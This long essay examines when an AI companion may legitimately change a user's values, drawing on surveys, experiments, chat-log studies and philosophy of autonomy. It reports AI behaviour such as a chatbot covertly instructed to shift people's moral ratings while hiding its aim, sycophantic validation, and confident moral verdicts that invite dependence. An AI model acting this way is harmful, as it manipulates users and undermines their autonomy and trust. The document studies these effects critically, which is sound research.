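# When a long-term AI companion may legitimately change a user's values

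## What it means for a companion to change someone's values

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a person returns to for company, support or intimacy. Some companies sell systems for this purpose, and many people use general chatbots such as ChatGPT the same way. Over months or years of talking to a companion, a person's values may change, so that they care less about their career, for example, or more about a cause. People also change one another's values through friendship, marriage, teaching and therapy, and they have rough ideas about when such influence is acceptable. It is an open question whether those ideas apply to a commercial system that remembers its users and that a company can alter at will. The question belongs to both ethics and AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act in accordance with human values.

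### Values, preferences and beliefs

A value is a lasting standard a person uses to judge what matters across many situations. A preference ranks particular options. A belief is something the person takes to be true, and a second-order preference is a preference about which preferences or values to have.

Suppose a woman takes the train to see her sister, although flying would be quicker. She prefers the train because she believes that flying harms the climate and she values protecting it. The long journey irritates her, and she wishes she did not mind slow travel; that wish is a second-order preference. Then she reads that airlines have switched to a clean fuel, so her belief changes and she books a flight. Her preference has reversed, but her value is the same. Her value would have changed if she had still believed that flying harms the climate but had stopped caring about the harm.

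*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI researchers have relied too heavily on preferences, which rank one option above another without recording why. It suggests modelling a decision in three stages. Someone deciding whether to fly, for example, evaluates the options by several standards, such as climate, time and cost, weighs those standards against one another as far as they can be weighed, and then chooses. A conversation can affect any of these stages. It can correct a fact about fuel, change how much an hour of travel time counts, or alter what the person understands by a good life. An observer who sees only that the person bought a plane ticket cannot tell which of these happened, so value change is hard to study from behaviour alone.

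### Who uses AI companions

Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on what researchers count. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) puts the share at 27% of American adults who use the internet. The polling firm YouGov screened 4,031 adults in May 2026 and interviewed the 1,000 who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including simple entertainment (Rainie and Husser, 2026). Two thirds of this group used it for entertainment, while 20% turned to AI when lonely and 9% used it for romantic chat, so the 27% overstates companionship in any strong sense. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) gives a better idea of the number of committed users because its question was narrower. It found that 35% of American adults had tried a companion app at least once and 8% called themselves frequent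 users.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. Those who had were lonelier on average than those who had not, but the survey could not establish whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI adds to loneliness, or something else explains both.

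Even under Elon University's loose definition, a good deal of the use is personal, and values come up in these conversations. Of the companion users, 31% considered the AI a friend, 39% had told it things they would not tell other people, and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer discuss personal matters with it. Some had used it to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs (26%) or their identity and sense of self-worth (21%).

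Four features separate a companion from a search engine or a single exchange with a chatbot, and each affects how a person's values might shift. Two of them are memory across sessions and a stable persona. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, take from social psychology the idea that a relationship needs continuity, with past exchanges shaping later ones. They noted early in 2025 that most chatbot sessions still started afresh, but the leading chatbots can now carry memories from one conversation to the next. A stable persona matters because people respond socially to a system that seems to have its own identity and to be the source of what it says. In Elon University's survey, 19% of companion users had given their chatbot a name and 16% had customised its personality.

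Personal disclosure gives the system information it can use to influence the user, and tends to come with attachment. Kirk and colleagues cite research in which people took advice more readily from people they felt close to. The remaining feature, which has no real counterpart among human friends, is that a company owns the companion and can change it. Kirk and colleagues describe users who were heartbroken after a change in policy on sexual content, and others who grieved when a service closed. By changing a persona overnight, a company can also change the direction in which it influences people, on purpose or by accident.

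### How companies train them

Developers first train a companion's language model to predict text from a very large body of human writing. They then shape its behaviour, and two methods matter most here. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate replies and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, then train the language model to produce replies the reward model scores highly. The other method uses written principles. In Constitutional AI, its best-known version, the language model generates critiques of its own drafts based on those principles and revises the drafts, and developers train it further on the revisions. A company that sells companions can add its own instructions about the character's name, manner and limits.

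Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that human ratings typically record judgments made in a particular context, such as how well a reply follows an instruction, and do not represent what a person prefers across contexts over an extended period. A rater who picks the more pleasing of two replies is not judging how a year of such replies would affect someone.

Training a model for approval has a known by-product, sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. People like agreement, so the training rewards it. Warmth seems to make the problem worse. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving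 unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. The finding is troubling for companions because warmth is much of what they are for. In an Elon University survey, 35% of users said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much.

### Legitimacy is about how a change came about

A value change is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whether or not the new value is a good one. Suppose a man becomes more generous because a friend told him invented stories about starving neighbours. He may well be a better man for it, but the friend still wronged him. Now suppose he instead reads widely, argues with people who disagree with him, and concludes that he owes strangers nothing. Many people would think less of him without finding fault in how he reached that conclusion.

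A practical reason for keeping the two questions apart is that people disagree deeply about which values are good, and few would want a company with millions of users to settle the matter for them. The person whose values changed can't settle it either, because their answer depends on when they are asked. A woman who has left her religion judges the change by her new values, but before she left she would have judged it by her old ones.

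Zhi-Xuan and colleagues encounter the same difficulty from the technical side. When preferences change through learning, an AI system could aim at what the person would want if better informed. But preferences also change through drift, through deliberate choice (such as practising an art form in order to appreciate it), or through adapting to surroundings that may be oppressive or addictive. In those cases the new preferences are no better informed than the old. Serving whatever the person currently wants does not solve the problem, because doing so may change what they want. Avoiding bad changes would require distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate value change. Nora Ammann tried to do this in 2023, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it is not obvious where to draw the line.

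Outcome and process are connected in one respect, because a troubling outcome is a reason to look harder at the process. If someone comes to favour cruelty after a year of conversation, most observers will reasonably suspect that something went wrong along the way.

### Four invented cases

The four people described here are invented. Each has talked regularly for many months with a companion that remembers earlier conversations and keeps the same name and manner.

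Ana works at a law firm, measures herself against her colleagues' titles, and dislikes this in herself. She asks her companion to help her care less about status. The companion begins to steer her away from comparisons and towards what she enjoyed in a day's work, and after six months promotions trouble her much less. She acted on a second-order preference to care less about status, but that preference didn't specify what she should care about instead. The companion's replies helped determine that.

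Ben doesn't ask his companion for anything. He chats with it in the evenings because it is easy and always available, and in time he comes to prefer confiding in it to confiding in friends. His situation seems common. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that more than a third of the adolescents and young adults in an 11-country survey had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. Ben's preference has changed, but his values may not have, since he may still think that friends should confide in one another and merely find the companion easier. If he no longer sees why friends should confide in one another, his values have changed too.

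Chitra's change begins with her beliefs. She grew up in a devout family and tells her companion about religious doubts she has shared with nobody else. After months of talking with it about suffering, scripture and what she would lose, she leaves her faith. Her sense of what she owes her parents and community also shifts. She weighs reasons throughout, which counts in favour of the change, but she does so almost entirely in conversation with a system trained partly on human approval.

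A companion can influence someone's values even when they appear unchanged, by slowing or preventing a change. Omar, for example, told his companion two years ago that he meant to become a surgeon. His interest has been moving elsewhere since, but the companion keeps bringing up the ambition and praising his commitment, and each time he puts off thinking about giving it up.

### Why a companion cannot stay neutral

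Every way a companion can reply has some effect on what the user comes to value, including the ways that look most passive. A companion therefore couldn't follow a rule to leave its users' values alone, which might otherwise answer all four cases.

Agreement is the plainest example of a companion influencing someone's values. When Omar mentions surgery and the companion praises him, he has a little more reason to feel that surgery is who he is. Disagreement also influences values. Kirk and colleagues describe the choice as a dilemma between a person's present and future selves, in which an AI relationship can cater to immediate preferences or challenge them where that would benefit the person in the long term.

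A companion can also influence a user's values by avoiding a subject. Suppose a developer has the companion decline to discuss religion, so it politely changes the subject when Chitra raises her doubts. She might take them to a priest or to an online forum full of former believers, or drop them because even the companion seems to find them improper. Each choice could affect her faith differently, and the refusal would help determine which one she makes. Ben's companion can lead him to see friends as dispensable just by being available every night, without anyone ever arguing that they are.

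A more sophisticated proposal would have the companion stay faithful to the values that the user has already expressed. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model that brings out what is wrong with this. Each simulated user holds a set of values V, which the model treats as a point in space. The user's assistant keeps a record M of those values and updates it at each step by moving a fraction λ of the way towards V. Two forces then act on the user. Experience pulls V towards the values that suit the user's circumstances, at a rate w, and the assistant, by behaving consistently with its record, pulls V back towards M with strength α. If circumstances drift at a constant speed v, then in the simplest version, with one user and one assistant, the user ends up trailing behind them by a distance of

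(v / w) × (1 + α/λ).

With no pull from the assistant (α = 0), the lag is v/w. At the default settings (α and λ both 0.1, w 0.05), the pull exactly doubles the lag, from 20 steps of drift to 40. The assistant has no agenda in this model. It only follows a record, and because that record is always somewhat out of date, it pulls the user towards the past.

Users don't necessarily notice that they have fallen behind. In the model, people keep using an assistant as long as its record resembles their present values, so a user who has fallen behind along with the assistant keeps using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. A faster-learning record (a larger λ) shrinks the extra lag, but an assistant whose record always matches the user reflects whatever the user feels that day, which brings back the problem of agreement.

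The model is limited as evidence because its designers assumed the backward pull rather than measuring it in real users. They also assumed that some set of values fits a person's circumstances best. That second assumption is tolerable for Omar, whose interests have visibly changed, but much harder to accept for Chitra, because people dispute which values she should end up with. The model does establish that fidelity to a user's past values is a form of influence whenever the user responds to it.

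Defenders of neutrality might accept that a companion influences its users, as long as nobody designs it to push them in a particular direction, or as long as it gives each side of a question a fair hearing. Both rules are sensible, but the first doesn't address unintended influence, such as sycophancy. The second works better for some questions than for others. A reply that presents the cases for and against God with equal care treats Chitra's faith as an open question, and many in her congregation would say that this already takes a side. Developers can't use either rule to decide what the companion should do when Ana asks for help, since declining leaves her with the value she wants to lose.

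## Evidence that conversations with AI change what people value

If every reply affects what a user comes to value, it matters how large those effects are and how long they last. An effect that fades within minutes is less worrying than one that builds up over a year. Researchers have measured how conversations with AI change people's judgments of particular acts, their preferences about whom to confide in and, over a single session, their broad values. Others have searched chat logs for people who let an AI make moral judgments for them, or have asked long-term users how they have changed.

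### A chatbot instructed to change moral ratings

For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In one, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again.

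For four of the acts, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to try to shift the participant's rating without revealing that aim. It was told to push ratings above 5 down, ratings below 5 up, and ratings of exactly 5 in either direction. For the other four acts, participants talked to a different chatbot about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again. The average ratings were as follows.

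| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter rating (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient rating (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shifts in both directions were statistically significant just after the conversation and two weeks later, while ratings after the unrelated chats did not change significantly. Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were too small to distinguish from chance.

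A weakness of the design is that the chatbot pushed nearly every rating towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Someone who gives an act an 8 may have been in a harsh mood, and will probably rate it a little lower next time whatever happens in between. The flat average for the unrelated chats doesn't rule out this effect, called regression to the mean, because high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up would cancel out.

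Teng and colleagues therefore split these control ratings into high and low groups and compared each with the matching persuaded ratings. During the five-minute chat, the persuaded ratings changed significantly and the control ratings did not, so regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the high control ratings fell significantly while the persuaded ones stayed roughly level. Teng and colleagues take that steadiness as evidence of lasting persuasion, but the controls were catching up. The researchers do not report a comparison of how much the two groups changed from the first rating to the last, which would settle the matter. Some of the two-week shift towards leniency would probably have happened without persuasion.

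Even a lasting shift in these ratings might not be a change in values, because values apply across many situations. To make a rating more lenient, the chatbot was instructed to mention considerations such as the pressure a wrongdoer was under or the chance of putting matters right. Someone who then judges the teacher less harshly may hold the same values as before and be imagining a more sympathetic teacher.

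The results for the 26 people in the top row of the table make a change of values look even less likely, because the chatbot shifted their ratings in both directions within about an hour. Two of the acts involved favouritism: a player passes the ball only to his close friends, and a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. A participant could have become stricter about the player but more lenient about the manager, which no single change in how much they cared about favouritism would explain. Asking about acts the chatbot never discussed would have better tested whether a general standard had changed. Teng and colleagues did ask how severely each wrongdoer should be punished. The overall effect on punishment was small and disappeared within two weeks, although people the chatbot had pushed towards strictness favoured heavier punishment by then.

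Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because the participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. That doesn't follow, since people can like someone they know is trying to change their mind. The participants may well have been unaware, since the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim. But a better test would have been to ask them whether they thought it was steering them.

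### Whom people confide in after a month of daily chats

Ben came to prefer confiding in his companion, though it had no instructions to persuade him. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that comes closer to his situation, run with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and the end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick both a chatbot and a human.

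The analysis included the 981 people, of 2,539 enrolled, who completed enough of the trial. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The changes depended heavily on what people had talked about.

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
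| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group to show how these preferences would have changed over the month without it. Random assignment partly compensates for this. A general change in attitudes to AI should have affected all three groups, yet preferences in the non-personal group barely changed. This is good evidence that the content of the conversations mattered, but it doesn't measure the total effect of having a companion. The heavy dropout and the groups' different starting levels are further reasons for caution, although the analysis adjusted for each person's starting preference.

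Shi and colleagues then used automated classifiers to find which behaviours in the conversations predicted the final choice. People whose feelings ChatGPT validated one standard deviation more often had about twice the odds of choosing AI at the end. Expressions of affection and of empathy were each associated with odds about 1.8 times as high, and empathy was also the strongest predictor of not choosing a human. These associations held after adjusting for the person's initial preference and assigned topic.

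However, participants' own behavior predicted their choice about as well as ChatGPT's. People who shared more problems or sought more support were also much more likely to choose AI. Chatbots respond with more sympathy when people open up, and people who are warming to AI probably open up more, so we can't conclude from these figures that validation caused the shift.

The same researchers ran two shorter experiments in which participants spent five minutes telling either an AI or a human stranger about a recent emotional experience. They assigned the listener at random, regardless of which one the participant had asked for. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

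Most participants already preferred AI before their five-minute conversations. Among people who talked to an AI, the share choosing AI rose only from about 68% to 70%. Among people who talked to a human, it fell from about 62% to 46%. Most of the gap therefore came from people moving towards humans after talking to one, rather than from AI attracting people. Those who moved towards humans had found their human listener much less judgmental than they expected. The wording of the choice changed slightly between the two occasions, so the comparison is approximate. Still, it suggests that a companion could also affect Ben by taking up evenings when he might have had a conversation that changed his mind about people.

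These results all concern preferences, and changed beliefs may explain much of the shift. After five minutes with an AI, participants rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than before. That higher opinion could lead them to turn to it more often without valuing friendship any less. The researchers also relied on what participants said they would do and did not track whom they later confided in.

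### Broad values after a single conversation

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a more direct way to measure values. His theory arranges 19 values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Values with a personal focus, which include openness to change and self-enhancement (the pursuit of success and power), are on one side, and values with a social focus, such as tradition, security and concern for others, are on the other. His questionnaire briefly describes 57 people, and respondents rate how much each one resembles them on a scale from 1 to 6.

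Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, split this questionnaire into three equivalent parts and gave them to 200 American adults in a single session of about half an hour. Before each part, participants read about a real dilemma between personal interests and obligations to others, and wrote advice for the person facing it. In one dilemma, a person had to decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city, although their partner liked their current city.

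Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending a decision or advocating any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Compared with the readers, those who talked to a chatbot moved towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points, or about a third to a half of a standard deviation. This is similar to the effects of experiments designed to change values. Most of the movement came from higher self-enhancement scores, and concern for others hardly fell in absolute terms. The difference had disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI.

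This is experimental support for the earlier claim that a companion can't stay neutral. The chatbots had instructions to favour no side, yet people's answers moved in the same direction with all three. People's opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how far their answers shifted, so a user's satisfaction would be a poor warning sign. But the conversations took several minutes longer than reading the summary, and the extra time to think may account for some of the effect.

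Rahman and colleagues suggest that the conversation altered which values were prominent in people's minds while they were reasoning. Their underlying values are unlikely to have changed and then changed back within half an hour. Even a temporary shift in which values are prominent could matter to someone who makes a big decision at the end of a long chat.

Differences between the experiments could explain why this effect faded quickly while the one in Hong Kong lasted two weeks. The Hong Kong chatbot was trying to persuade participants, and they rated the same acts they had discussed, so they may have remembered the arguments or their own last answer. Brief efforts to change broad values can also have lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, without a chatbot, whose effects were still detectable four weeks later. They leave open whether a temporary shift would accumulate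 or wear off if someone had such chatbot conversations every day.

### People who hand their moral judgments to Claude

Chat logs have the advantage that users choose what to talk about and for how long. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, used Claude models to classify the conversations.

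One study looked for, among other things, "value judgment distortion", which occurs when someone makes a value judgment that isn't true to their own values. In its example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. They know the forest matters ecologically, but a conversation with an AI pressures them, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first. It would also be a distortion if the AI pressured someone who put economic needs first into favouring the forest.

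A transcript rarely reveals what a person's own values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. By this they mean that a user delegates moral judgments to the AI, which creates an opening for its values to replace their own. They rated this potential on four levels:

- **None:** the AI helps the user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives.
- **Mild:** the user occasionally asks for its opinion but keeps authority over the judgment.
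- **Moderate:** the user regularly treats it as the judge of right and wrong, for instance by asking whether they are a good person.
- **Severe:** the user systematically outsources moral judgment, for instance by saying they trust only the AI's ethical guidance.

Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations showed severe potential for value judgment distortion. The researchers also looked for potential belief distortion and for users delegating important personal decisions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software. The risk is therefore concentrated in the kind of conversation people have with companions.

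In a typical case of value judgment distortion potential, someone described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong, or whether their partner was manipulating them. Claude gave a confident verdict, and users rarely pushed back. But people can ask for a verdict without changing their values, as they do with friends and priests, and some users may have weighed Claude's answer against other advice afterward. The classification was also fairly coarse. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can mean confusing mild with moderate.

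Sharma and colleagues found no completed value judgment distortion in the 1.5 million conversations, but did find completed distortions of belief (0.048%) and action (0.018%). They point out that this is only weak evidence that completed value judgment distortion didn't occur. Their classifiers relied on signs within a single conversation, such as a user expressing regret, and someone who later regrets a judgment may never go back and tell Claude.

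A more basic problem with using regret as a sign is that people judge a change by the values they hold afterwards, so the method is most likely to miss changes that last. If Chitra's companion had pushed her out of her faith by unfair means and she were now content without it, her conversations might contain no sign that anything had gone wrong.

The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for value judgment distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, which is a concern if developers train models on such ratings. The classifiers evidently did flag some completed cases in this sample, because Sharma and colleagues report that users rated them well below average. They say the ratings were low because signs of completion often include regret. Users thus seem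 to like receiving moral verdicts at the time, though some later regret it.

The ratings are limited evidence of what people want. Users who rate conversations may be unusual, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that helped them form their own judgment.

### Changes that long-term users report

Interviewers can ask about changes that took months. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people who had been in relationships with AI companions for 4 to 28 months. A few attributed major changes in belief to their companion's influence, and one said the companion had played a part in their leaving a religion.

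This person is the closest real counterpart to Chitra, but we can't tell from the report what the companion contributed. People leave religions for many reasons, and someone who already has doubts may look for a sympathetic listener. Lee and colleagues also list this interviewee among those who used custom prompts to shape their companion's personality. Any influence therefore came partly from a character the person had helped create, which makes it harder to say whose influence it was.

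*Interpersonalized Affordances* (Eom and Renner, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. One said that the companion had the effect of "sharpening my world views" because it helped them articulate feelings about identity and ethics. That person may have been discovering what they already valued, or the companion's agreement may have turned a passing opinion into a firm one, and the two could feel much the same to them.

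A second interviewee had become more confident and wanted more human company. They didn't know whether this came from the AI's constant affirmation or from working through psychological problems with it. This is the opposite of the average shift away from humans in the month-long trial, so an average effect is a poor guide to how a particular person will change. A third had used a chat daily for six months to analyse their social interactions, then deleted it because they could now do this on their own.

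Both teams recruited largely through online communities for people with AI companions, which probably left out many who had tried one and stopped. Eom and Renner caution that people's recollections can't establish how companions affected them. The interviews are still useful because they identify changes that participants consider important and that a questionnaire about moral scenarios would have missed.

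### Ratings, preferences and deep values

The evidence is strongest for moral ratings made just after a conversation. A chatbot instructed to persuade can shift people's judgments of particular acts within five minutes, and part of the shift probably lasts two weeks. The month-long trial supports the claim that ordinary use can change preferences. Personal or open-ended conversations with ChatGPT made people more willing to confide in AI than non-personal conversations did.

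The experiments establish only a shift in deep values that disappeared by the next task. None of the studies described here measured the same people's broad values before and after months with a companion. *AI and My Values* (2026) had many of the elements of such a study. Its 20 participants chatted with a bot called Day for about a month and filled in Schwartz's full questionnaire. But the researchers used the answers as a baseline for judging how well an AI could infer people's values from the chats, not whether the chats changed those values.

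Lasting change in deep values therefore remains plausible but unproven. People's broad values usually change over years, so even a well-designed month-long study could easily miss a slow effect. To detect one, researchers would need to measure values repeatedly over a much longer period, in people with AI companions and similar people without them.

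## Whose change it is: endorsement, history and self-direction

If a companion changes what someone values, it matters whether the new value is the person's own or something the companion put there. Philosophers usually discuss this as a question of autonomy, which means governing oneself. Some look at what the person now thinks of the value, some at how it arose, and some at the person's relationships.

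### Approving of one's own values

Many modern accounts begin with the fact that people have opinions about their own desires. Harry Frankfurt built a theory of free will on this in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He imagined three drug addicts who have the same physical craving and always give in to it:

- The unwilling addict hates the craving and wants his desire to abstain to win.
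- The wanton addict never considers which of his desires he would like to act on.
- The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded.

According to Frankfurt, the unwilling addict can sensibly say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. The willing addict can't say this, because he has made the desire his own. He takes the drug of his own free will, even though his will isn't free, since his craving would overpower him whatever he thought of it. Ana began in a position like the unwilling addict's, since a concern for status moved her and she wished it didn't.

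Frankfurt wrote about desires and free will, but other philosophers soon applied the idea to autonomy. Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, held that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them, and that the process of identifying must itself meet certain standards. This is Gerald Dworkin, whose conditions Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, sets out before arguing that someone could meet both and still lack autonomy. Applied to a value, they are:

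1. **Authenticity:** after critical reflection, the person identifies with the value.
2. **Procedural independence:** nothing has influenced that identification in a way that makes it alien to the person.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that two readings of "identify" both raise problems. If identifying with a value only means acknowledging that one has it, the unwilling addict identifies with his craving. If it means approving of the value, the condition is too strict, because people have many traits that are plainly theirs but that they don't approve of. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, calls having such traits "authentic alienation" and argues that it is a problem for every theory based on endorsement.

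Dworkin later dropped the requirement that people identify with their desires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. He instead required, among other things, the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire. This allows people who dislike some of their own traits to count as autonomous. It also makes the test much easier to pass, since almost any adult who uses a companion could ask the question, even if they never do.

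### When someone else produces the approval

Anyone skilled enough to change a person's values may also be able to change what the person thinks of those values. The best-known example is Alfred Mele's, which *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) retells. Beth is an exceptionally sweet woman who worked for years to overcome the cruelty of her teens. Chuck enjoys torturing animals and has trained himself out of any guilt about it. While Beth sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and replaces them with Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits her values perfectly. She wants it to move her to act, and it does.

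Beth satisfies Frankfurt's conditions as well as the willing addict does, yet many people doubt that she acted freely. A companion can't replace someone's values overnight, but over a year it could encourage a new value while helping the person find reasons to be glad of it. Asking them at the end whether they endorse the value would then partly measure how successfully the companion had influenced them.

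One response is to ask whether Beth also approves of her approval of the desire to kill. But the psychologists could have tampered with that judgment too, and with each further judgment used to check it. Frankfurt thought a person could end this series by making a decisive commitment, after which further questions have no point. This explains how someone can reasonably stop reflecting, but it doesn't help detect manipulation, because Beth is as decisive as anyone could be.

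Frankfurt accepted the awkward result. In a footnote, he supposed that someone else had deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and said that both people might then be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He compared them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment. Each is fully, but not solely, responsible for turning it on.

Cyr defends Frankfurt by pointing out that nobody chooses the character they start life with. He draws on a story by Greg Egan in which a man named Mark gets a brain implant based on records of 4,000 dead men. Mark worries that he hasn't really chosen the woman he loves, then reflects that everybody's feelings come from ancestors they didn't pick. Cyr argues that no one could ever act freely if doing so required control over the origins of one's character.

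This is a good reply to the claim that Beth isn't responsible for killing George, but it does much less to excuse the psychologists. Unlike a newborn, Beth already had values that could be erased, and she had spent years developing them. So even if Frankfurt and Cyr are right that an implanted value can become the person's own, the way it was implanted may still have been wrong, and the person's endorsement afterward can't establish that the change was legitimate.

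### How the value arose

Dworkin's second condition already refers to the past, but it doesn't identify the influences that make an identification alien. John Christman tried to do better in 1991 with a test of how a desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions, which amount to the following:

1. The person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
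2. The lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. The person's reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

This gives the expected answer about Beth. She was asleep, but she was a sweet woman when she went to bed and would certainly have resisted if she had known what was happening. The drawback is that the test rules out any change that a person's old values would lead them to resist. Some people, such as a drinker whose family pushes him into treatment, fight a change at every stage and are sincerely grateful for it later.

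In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) recognised that his focus on desires had been narrow. In 2009 he restated the account to cover a person's basic values and commitments, and moved the test to the present. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) quotes the new conditions in full. The person must be able to form intentions based on the value and to reflect on it critically. It must also be true that if they reflected at length on the value and the process that produced it, they would not feel alienated from it. Alienation means feeling and judging that the value has no place in an acceptable story of one's life. Nothing may distort this reflection.

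The newer test suits companions partly because it requires less than approval, so Ana could pass it even if she found some of her new attitudes a little silly. It also depends on information that a company may have and the user may not. Suppose Ana learned that the company had trained her companion to steer people towards hobbies because users with hobbies kept their subscriptions longer. If she still held her new values after learning this, she would have better grounds for calling them her own.

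But Beth would judge the process by the values it gave her. She now thinks that morality is for weaklings, so she might be grateful to the psychologists. Christman could answer that her new values make no sense as a continuation of her life, though many religious converts also describe a complete break with their past. He could also say that the psychologists distorted her ability to reflect. Quante points out that the verdict would then depend mainly on the ban on distortion, and very little on the absence of alienation.

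Quante sees a further difficulty in letting the reflection be hypothetical. Someone has to judge how Beth would react, and needs a standard for doing so. If the standard is her present psychology, a thorough manipulator will already have altered it so that she would not object. Using a general view of how sensible people react would mean that the test no longer depends on how Beth herself would react.

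His solution is to treat adults as autonomous by default and to ask, case by case, whether there is a specific reason for doubt. This avoids interrogating everyone who changes their mind, and it fits how people normally treat one another. But the default is meant to protect people from interference by others who think they know better, and it doesn't entitle a company to assume that its own influence was harmless. We can respect Chitra's decision to leave her faith and still investigate what her companion was doing.

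Mele's own view, which Cyr says others share, is that someone acts freely only if they lack a history like Beth's, in which others have manipulated them in a certain way. What Beth would think of her treatment makes no difference. It is hard to specify what kind of manipulation counts, because philosophers dispute how to define manipulation.

### Relationships that build or erode autonomy

Relational accounts start from people's dependence on one another. Many of the philosophers who developed them are feminists who thought the tests above would pass too many people. A woman might calmly endorse her husband's authority over her, for example, because she has absorbed that view from everyone she knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several conditions these accounts add.

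Marina Oshana argues that autonomy requires a kind of independence in a person's actual circumstances, so a woman who lives under someone else's command is not autonomous, even if she freely chose to. Oshana and Natalie Stoljar have also been associated with the requirement that autonomous people be able to recognise certain basic moral claims, such as their own equal standing. Other writers emphasise self-trust, which people need to act on their own judgment and which depends on recognition from others. Catriona Mackenzie, who helped to establish the relational approach with Stoljar, separates autonomy into several dimensions, so a relationship can strengthen a person's autonomy in one respect while weakening it in another.

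Critics reply that these conditions presuppose a view of how people ought to live. A nun who has thought hard about her vow of obedience would fail Oshana's test, and so would anyone else whose way of life involves submission. Defenders answer that the conditions can rest on modest values that reasonable people with very different outlooks would accept. Critics can also explain the troubling cases without these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that tests like Christman's are fairly demanding, and that victims of oppression may already fail them because their circumstances prevent proper reflection.

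Accounts that base autonomy on self-trust also face counterexamples. People who escaped from slavery trusted their own judgment although the society around them denied that it was worth listening to, which suggests that recognition helps to produce autonomy but isn't strictly necessary for it. A brash teenager may have plenty of self-trust and poor judgment, which suggests that confidence alone is not enough.

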